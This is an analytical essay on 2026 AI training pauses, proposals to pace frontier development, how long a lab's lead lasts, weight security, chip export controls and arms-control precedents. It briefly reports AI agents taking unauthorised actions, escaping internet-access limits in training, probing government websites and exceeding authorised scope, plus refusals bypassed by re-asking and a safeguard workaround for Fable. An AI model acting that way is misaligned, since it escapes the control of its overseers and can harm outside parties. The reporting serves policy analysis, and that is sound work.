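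OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and the Associated Press and Reuters reported on its September actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covers what Anthropic did that summer. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* covers the steps Anthropic announced on 30 November.

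| Company and date | What prompted it | What stopped | For how long | What continued or followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face incident | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Two weeks; the large run until 28 August | GPT-6 Astra began rolling out on 3 September |
| Anthropic, summer (disclosed 31 August) | Unauthorised actions by its models | Outside tests of hacking ability, riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, and new product features | Several weeks for the reinforcement learning | Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September |
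| OpenAI, by 25 September | An agent got round limits on its internet access during training | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | End date unclear | GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, came out by early October |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Its public release, planned for October | Permanently, for that version | GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 19 November |
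| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident, according to Anthropic, but a higher safety standard | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | Pretraining for at least six weeks, until January; no end date reported for releases | Existing models stayed on sale, including Claude Fable 5.2, released by 19 November |

Reports differ on the cause of OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to the agent in the table, while the Associated Press connected it with incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra was available less than eight weeks later, so at least some of the training had presumably restarted by then.

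These interruptions took Anthropic staff away from their usual work. Axios reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, gave pretraining researchers safety work, and let each group return only after it had met set security criteria. Axios also writes that "neither is stopping", meaning that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some of their work but continued the rest.

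The November delay went further. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. It had also built highly restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said this number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. These fixes show how much extra time can help with possession, and how weak the protection of a leading company's secrets may have been before.

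Withholding a finished model from the public can still leave risks from its internal use. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #188* that OpenAI had to pull GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures. That protected customers from a model that exceeded its authority, but OpenAI still had the model. If OpenAI used it for its own research, the failure could affect later systems even without a public release. A pause addresses that danger only if it also stops internal use, as OpenAI's wording in September seemed to do for its most capable models.

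### Slowing down together

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. The idea of pacing was already in circulation. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* dates the staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" to the end of July, though Axios describes the letter as signed jointly by the frontier companies themselves.

Amodei thinks the proposal to pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks current models are capable enough to study, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. By pacing he means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not that they stop training.

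He proposed three steps. First, companies would give independent experts, called embedded evaluators, the same kind of access as employees so that they could check safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

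OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Alberto also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the main dissenter among the American chief executives. In mid-September he implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its own model, Muse, over safety and security concerns. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony.

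Developers could support the proposal in general without doing anything, so the promise on evaluators is a better test. By the end of November, Amodei had written that Anthropic had begun working with them. OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November, though Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, calls its evaluators only "somewhat embedded". The White House accord asks the other signatories to take similar steps.

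Amodei writes, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that "embedded evaluators can check at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. An evaluator inside Anthropic could, for instance, see the original training schedule and say whether the company postponed anything, which outsiders can't confirm from a press release. But few organisations have the trust and the staff to do this. ChinaTalk's panel spoke of METR's "monopoly on trust" and doubted that any of these arrangements would last without legislation.

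Companies would also need to agree on what they are slowing. Nathan Lambert, a writer on AI models who took part in that discussion, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause". OpenAI has suggested one measure, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure means progress. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time. Base models have only been through pretraining, so their perplexity would not reflect gains from reinforcement learning or better tools.

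In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit, which the laboratories would set together based on how well researchers can understand and supervise their models, according to Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026). This would tie the pace of development to behavioural control, so a company that understood its models better could go faster. The laboratories would also have to agree on a measure of understanding, which may be even harder than agreeing on a measure of capability.

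Hours later Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, published an essay giving a more dramatic account of how little time is left. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reports his claim that AI is already intelligent enough to far surpass people in every field, but still needs specialist knowledge, practical infrastructure and experiments. Wang cited a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, that a mathematician at Anthropic had found with Claude's help and announced two days earlier. He considers AI research far less demanding than that, so he expects models to automate it.

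Meta brought in Wang as part of an investment of about $14.3 billion in his company, Scale AI. Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement. He also calls it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left, and he wants the industry to leave its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes that he doesn't say whether Meta is on that path. Expansión says that Wang's essay proposed no specific changes, and that readers questioned his warning because he is competing to build superintelligence.

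In his reply the next day, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang cited the delay to Muse. He also said Zuckerberg wanted every laboratory, including Meta's, to use the vast majority of its computing power for serving customers instead of for recursive self-improvement. An outsider could in principle check such a rule by auditing how a company uses its chips. But "vast majority" is imprecise, and the rule would suit a company that makes its money from consumer services.

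In his second essay, of 30 November, Amodei suggested that the law might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's own waiting period, which it adopted alone, is 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it would accept if every company had to. The gap is a rough measure of how much competition shortens the delay, though there may also be practical reasons for starting small. Common Dreams also reports that some safety experts think even the proposed law would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

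### Can companies afford to wait?

The record of 2026 can be read in two ways. The hopeful reading is that leading developers can stop for safety and withstand the losses. The other is that they stop only briefly, after something has gone wrong, and while their rivals are also slowing down.

Release dates give the hopeful reading some support. OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra and had released a successor by 19 November, at most seven weeks after Astra was due. Mowshowitz reports that the new model matched Claude Fable 5.2 on one capability index and trailed it by three points on another. So after two pauses and a cancelled release, OpenAI was still level or nearly level with its main rival. But Anthropic had slowed down too, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have kept up if Anthropic had used those months to try to pull ahead.

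Revenue so far is a poor guide to what developers have sacrificed by pausing, because most of the pauses stopped training but not sales. Customers keep paying for existing models, and the loss comes months later if a rival's next model is better. Anthropic's decision to stop work on new product features was a more immediate sacrifice. Scripps News reports that Amodei calls Anthropic's delays costly, and he writes that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

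Anthropic's share price also provides little evidence of how investors view delays. The company reached a value of $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November, and announced its six-week delay eleven days later. By then its value had fallen to around $1.3 trillion, amid a wider fall in AI shares. Investors bought into a company that had publicly promised to pace itself, but they did so before they knew about the delay.

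The sceptical reading fits OpenAI well, since each of its interruptions followed an incident or a failed test, and it also fits what Anthropic did in the summer. It fits the November delay less well, because Anthropic says that no incident or suspected incident prompted it. Amodei's claim that Anthropic gave up much of its lead by holding back an earlier model would be the best evidence for the hopeful reading if anyone outside the company could confirm it. thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances in ways that aren't obvious.

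Readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong discussed whether the pause really delayed Anthropic's work. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have used the time for the next stage anyway. Another, RogerDearnaley, saw the costly staffing changes as a sign that the delay was real, but noted that OpenAI had had to slow down by about the same amount that autumn. If so, Anthropic could pause without losing much ground to its closest rival.

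RogerDearnaley also explained why a worried company might refuse to stop alone. Suppose it thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone then makes things worse, even though the company sees a one in five chance that its own work ends in disaster. These numbers are the commenter's, not Anthropic's. The reasoning is sound on its own terms, but OpenAI could make the same argument about Anthropic. If each company believes it is the careful one, both will go ahead, and at least one of them will be wrong about the odds.

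How long a company can wait therefore depends heavily on its lead. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead and just under a quarter of a six-month one. Anthropic could delay that long a few times before a Chinese developer caught up, provided that developer had to do its own research rather than copy Anthropic's.

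## How long a breakthrough can be kept from rivals

A developer can delay for safety without losing its lead only if rivals can't quickly get hold of whatever put it ahead. Recent measurements put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, roughly three to eight months behind the best closed ones, which stay on their developers' computers. But these figures measure how long rivals took to match a product, and the breakthrough behind it may stay secret for more or less time than that. A rival can match a model by a different method, and a laboratory can use a breakthrough internally for months before selling anything based on it.

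### How advances get out

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not explain how it had trained the model. DeepSeek worked out a method that gave similar results and released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) says R1 was 130 days behind the closed frontier when it came out. R1 is probably the best recent case of independent rediscovery, although OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had also given rivals a hint by showing that the approach worked.

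DeepSeek then published a paper on its method, so nobody else had to rediscover it. Publication is the quickest way for an advance to spread, but a company can choose not to publish.

Releasing a model's weights gives rivals the model itself, though not always the method used to train it. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer that releases weights can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and that users can remove the safeguards. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers got round the refusal by asking again. A developer therefore has to take any precautions before the release. Abdullahi reports in *China’s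 Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai, another Chinese company, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work.

Staff take knowledge with them when they change employers. In 2025 Meta hired Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and made him chief scientist of its superintelligence laboratory. Even researchers who take no files bring valuable knowledge from years of work, such as which experiments failed. California, where most leading American laboratories are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor.

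Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that distillation explains much of China's progress, which several Chinese laboratories deny. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article in the newsletter Interconnects, explains Z.ai's progress more simply, saying that the company is very good at its work and has been building this line of models for longer than almost anyone. Both explanations may be partly true. Distillation passes on some of a model's abilities but not the method that produced them, so a company that relies on it may struggle to make further advances on its own.

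The clearest recent case of theft is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and supercomputers for the benefit of China. He took designs for infrastructure rather than a model. There is no public evidence that any government has stolen a frontier model's weights, but a competent spy service would try to hide such a theft.

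If a laboratory used a breakthrough only internally, rivals could not get it from publications or open weights, and most distillation would be impossible. They could still get it through departing staff, theft or rediscovery. The measured gaps between leaders and followers come largely from a period when followers could study the leaders' products, so a well-kept internal breakthrough might stay out of rivals' hands for longer than one would expect from those gaps.

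### What the measured gaps cover

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability, which it has used to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025.

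This test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in as few as 5 percent of the simulated samples that Epoch uses to represent statistical error. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's, the gap grows to six months. Epoch gives two reasons the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models.

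An analysis on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that public benchmarks understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. Some of the difference may not be real, because people who run private tests often keep their questions secret by using outside hosting companies, which may run the open models badly.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also found an eight-month gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had compared the model to much newer American ones. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda and points out that an independent index shows a fairly constant gap, while CAISI's results show a widening one. Interconnects objects that the testers run models in a simple standard set-up, without the coding tools that developers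 train them to use, so the results may not reflect what a customer gets. The same objection applies to Epoch's index.

AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks without active defenders, it matched a model almost seven months older. One of these attacks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI warns against extending these results to other abilities. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up.

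They may have stopped catching up since. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months in October 2026, using different tests and the newer GLM-5.3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models. Yet Raschka puts the same model only 95 days behind on general ability. A developer's lead in a dangerous skill can therefore be longer than its lead in general ability.

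Raschka's figures are the most recent. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so a single reading is weak evidence of the trend.

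| Measurement | Gap | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Unreleased models; most private tests |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, several fields | About 8 months | Performance with the developers' own tools |
| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Other abilities; defended networks |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Other abilities |
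| Raschka, general ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Private models |

Tom's Hardware reported in November that the gap might grow to nine months because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and American developers were making distillation harder. Raschka's index showed no widening by early December, but it was too soon to expect any.

### When a tenth of the computing power is enough

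A rival that knows how to copy a breakthrough may still lack the chips to do it. This protection weakens as developers find ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. Suppose a laboratory makes a breakthrough with a training run too large for most rivals to match. The time until a weaker rival can reproduce the result is 12 months × log(shortfall) ÷ log(rate), where the shortfall is the computing power required today divided by what the rival has, and the rate is the factor by which the requirement falls each year.

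| Yearly fall in computing needed | Rival with half the power | Rival with a tenth | Rival with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 times | 5 months | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16 times | 3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 times | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, gives the slowest rate. It estimates that the computing a language model needs to reach a given performance halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a gain of a little under threefold a year. The 95 percent confidence interval is five to fourteen months, or about 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it misses later improvements from reinforcement learning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and others, puts many tests on a common scale and estimates a gain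 of roughly sixfold a year, also with a wide margin of error.

Both of the fastest rates come from one analysis that Aaron Scher published on LessWrong in December 2025. Using models from 2023 to 2025, he estimated how fast the minimum computing needed for each level of ability fell. The median across levels was a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by his trust in each estimate was a factor of 60. He warned that the analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes. He forecast a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

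Scher's rates are high partly because they measure catching up, which can include distillation from stronger models and training aimed at the benchmarks. They are therefore relevant to a follower with access to the leader's products. For a breakthrough that a laboratory kept entirely to itself, a rate of three or six may be a better guide. All the estimates also depend on knowing how much computing went into each model, which companies often don't disclose. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 "speculative".

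The table assumes that the rival's computing power stays the same. If it doubles each year while the amount required falls threefold, the shortfall shrinks sixfold a year, and a rival with a tenth of the required power catches up in 15 months instead of 25. The catch-up period starts only when the rival learns the method or finds one as good, so a leak could shorten the leader's protection by years.

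### Guarding weights and guarding ideas

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, sets out five security levels, each meant to defeat a certain kind of attacker.

| Security level | Attacker it should defeat | Attacker's rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, some days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, some weeks, $10,000 |
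| 3 | A criminal gang, or an insider | Ten people, some months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading spy agency's routine operation | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading spy agency's top priority | A thousand people, some years, $1 billion |

Stealing a key breakthrough towards superintelligence would surely be a top priority for some rival. Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach the fifth security level, which is meant to stop most top-priority attacks by the most capable states. They thought getting there would probably take at least five years and help from national security agencies.

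Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 and said the new measures should stop most attackers other than states, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable governments. By that description, it was at about the third level or slightly below. It has since built the restricted computing clusters and made the thousands of repairs it described in November 2026, so it may have moved up. Companies publish too little for outsiders to place any of them on the scale with confidence, which is reasonable because a list of weaknesses would help attackers.

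Model weights are so large that a defender can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the cluster. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At a limit of one megabyte per second, a thief would need almost twelve days of uninterrupted copying, and somebody would have a good chance of noticing. Anthropic uses limits of this kind.

The defences around a model's weights do nothing to protect an algorithmic idea, which may fit on one page or in one person's head. A laboratory can divide the work so that few people know the whole method, but researchers who can't discuss their results make slower progress and catch fewer of each other's mistakes. Automated research might change this. If AI systems made the discoveries and ran the experiments, fewer people would need to know the details, and the ideas would sit behind the same defences as the weights.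 The ideas would then be easier to keep from rivals, but harder for the laboratory's own staff to check.

### Selling chips and withholding them

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China but has repeatedly changed its rules for weaker ones. It restricted Nvidia's H20 in 2025, then allowed some deliveries that August. In December President Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the government would review the customers, and every chip would pass through the United States for inspection and a 25 percent duty.

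According to Tom's Hardware, officials apparently reasoned, like Krishnan, that H200 sales could slow China's own chipmakers, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation would remain unavailable to China. This argument is serious if the goal is a long-term lead in chips, but weaker if a key breakthrough may be close, because Tom's Hardware calls the H200 fully capable of training modern large models.

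Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China. Washington permitted small quantities for designated Chinese customers from February 2026, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026), which draws on Nvidia's account. Authorised deliveries brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to late July, when the company described itself as practically shut out of the Chinese market.

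Chinese firms that couldn't lawfully buy advanced chips also rented computing power from data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which became leading importers of the chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, had seemed to permit this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the export rules.

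On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a rule to close this route, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the main provision requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that they know will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. Linked data centres count as one. Chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if their owner starts renting them out in this way. Another provision requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

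The threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, a strong open model from January 2026. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about seven and a half months to perform that many operations. They would take about seven years to train GPT-5, based on Epoch's speculative estimate of the computing it required. The rule therefore blocks large training runs much more than small ones. It will block less each year if the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling, unless BIS lowers the threshold.

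A company might also rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres. The rule also depends on suppliers and operators finding out who really owns their customers, which can be hard, as the Megaspeed case suggests. In 2024, US officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

Divisions within the US government have also slowed it down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump then suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written its new rule. Lutnick's department both restricts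 American AI exports and runs the programme that promotes them.

But the rule also ended a control on exporting the weights of advanced models when it formally repealed the Biden administration's framework for chip exports, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The government had never enforced that framework, so little changes immediately. Weights, however, are the product of the computing the rule protects, so a country that wants to keep a breakthrough has more reason to control weights than chips.

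### The weekend nobody could use Fable

The government can still restrict a particular model, as it showed in June 2026. In April, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, to a limited group of organisations, about 200 according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). In June, it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected users. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had safeguards against hacking that Mythos partly lacked.

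Days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers that day to be sure of complying. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the government's concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic also reported that, in the demonstration it saw, someone had used the method to find a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find.

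National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes what it calls the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The controls applied to foreigners inside the United States because the law can treat giving them access to a technology as an export.

The order did little to secure possession of the weights, which had stayed with Anthropic throughout, and nobody had accused the company of losing them. Cutting off users does prevent distillation and misuse, but the order cut off paying customers and any foreign employees who were testing or securing the models. Read literally, it would also have excluded Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Restricting access by nationality can therefore weaken behavioural control, because some of the people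 best able to find a model's faults are foreign nationals.

Two weeks later, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had closed the gap, which would make it pointless to restrict one company's product. That was probably premature, since CAISI judged GLM-5.2, then the leading open model for hacking, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. But an attacker doesn't always need the strongest model. Epoch researchers later used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Restricting the best model helps only if defenders use the extra months it gives them to repair their software.

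### How much safety work fits into the lead

Some safety work fits easily within the lead a developer has over its rivals. In the weeks before Fable's launch, Anthropic and its outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. About two months passed between the limited release of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable, which is two thirds of the 93-day gap on Raschka's index and a quarter of CAISI's eight-month gap. The 2026 pauses for which companies gave a length were even shorter.

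The work that matters most for superintelligence would probably take longer than a lead lasts. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment research, and even one year is longer than any of the measured gaps. RAND's researchers expected the highest level of security to take five years, which is several times longer than any of them. If a developer with an eight-month lead stopped for a year while its rivals kept going, it would end up four months behind, assuming the gap measured their speed correctly.

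The leading American companies are often within a few months of each other, so the nearest rival is usually closer than the gap between closed and open models suggests. A company that could keep its discovery from every Chinese laboratory for a year might still have only weeks before an American competitor found it independently. The companies could lengthen that interval by agreement, but not by improving their security.

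## What rival states have agreed about dangerous technologies

An agreement among American companies would not slow Chinese developers, so gaining much time for safety work would probably require an agreement between governments. Rival governments have tried to make such agreements before, about weapons they were still competing to build. In 1946 they failed to agree on how to control the atomic bomb. A 1987 treaty on missiles worked well for about two decades. The 1972 ban on biological weapons is still in force, although the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale soon after signing.

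### An offer to give up the bomb

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous step in atomic energy, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material, and would license harmless work such as medical research. Once the authority was running, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and share what it knew.

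The idea of international ownership came from an American study that March, largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. He and his colleagues doubted that inspectors could police plants belonging to governments. The same plant could supply a power station or a bomb, so an inspector would have to guess what its managers intended. If the authority alone could own such plants, a government would break the rules just by having one, and inspectors would not have to guess its intentions. Baruch added a rule that no country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment.

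Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, and that a committee work on how to enforce the ban.

Each side had good reason to refuse the other's plan. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States, the only country with bombs, to give them up and trust the Soviet Union, a closed society, not to build any in secret. Baruch's would have opened Soviet territory to foreign inspectors and put Soviet uranium under the control of an authority with a Western majority, while the Americans kept their bombs until some later stage. In August 1945 Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he probably would not have given it up on any terms.

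The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan got no further, because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The competition had continued while the commission worked. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July, and in August President Truman signed a law that stopped officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb.

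Baruch was offering the Soviet Union knowledge that it largely had already, in part through spying, and asking for control of uranium, which it badly needed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and American officials didn't find out until 1949. David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, and he treats a shortage of uranium as the main thing that slowed its bomb project.

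General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had thought the monopoly might last twenty years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb after four, in August 1949. If American leaders had known how short their lead was, they might have offered better terms, or they might just have built more bombs.

### Missiles that inspectors could count

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but no other weapons. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of these missiles and the United States 846. Each side could remove and keep the nuclear warheads before destroying the missiles.

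Inspectors counted the missiles at their bases, watched crews destroy them, and came back at short notice to check that no missiles had been brought back. In the early years each side could make up to twenty such visits a year. For thirteen years American inspectors also kept watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk made a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, but one stage of that missile looked very similar to a stage of the banned SS-20, so the Americans were allowed to measure large shipments leaving the factory and look inside some of them.

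American inspectors under the INF Treaty could not examine warhead designs or find out what Soviet engineers knew, but they did not need to. The banned missiles were large, came from a few factories, and needed trained crews and flight tests that satellites and radar could detect. A country might have hidden a handful, but that would have made little difference when each side had thousands of other nuclear weapons. The ban was also complete, which made violations easier to prove. Once the deadline for destruction had passed, a single missile was proof of a violation, whereas under a limit of a hundred missiles, an inspector who found one would have had to account for all the others.

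The two countries kept competing in long-range missiles, submarines, bombers and missile defence research. Competition had also helped to produce the treaty. The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 missile in the 1970s, and the United States responded from 1983 by putting missiles in Western Europe, some of which could have hit Soviet territory within minutes. Soviet negotiators walked out but later returned, and Gorbachev gave up more than twice as many missiles as Reagan to get rid of the American ones.

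This is good evidence for Aschenbrenner's idea of negotiating from strength. But Reagan could trade those missiles away because the United States could do without them. A government that thought superintelligence would decide everything would find it much harder to trade away its lead.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile the treaty banned. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. An agreement between two rivals can also fail because of a third country. President Trump had complained that China, which had never signed the treaty, was free to build missiles that the United States could not.

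### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Whether work is allowed therefore depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to develop a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, though both require much of the same equipment.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Verification may have seemed less urgent to American officials because President Nixon had already given up the country's biological weapons in 1969. His advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons.

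The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that administered the treaty, expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed more dangerous strains. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, according to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

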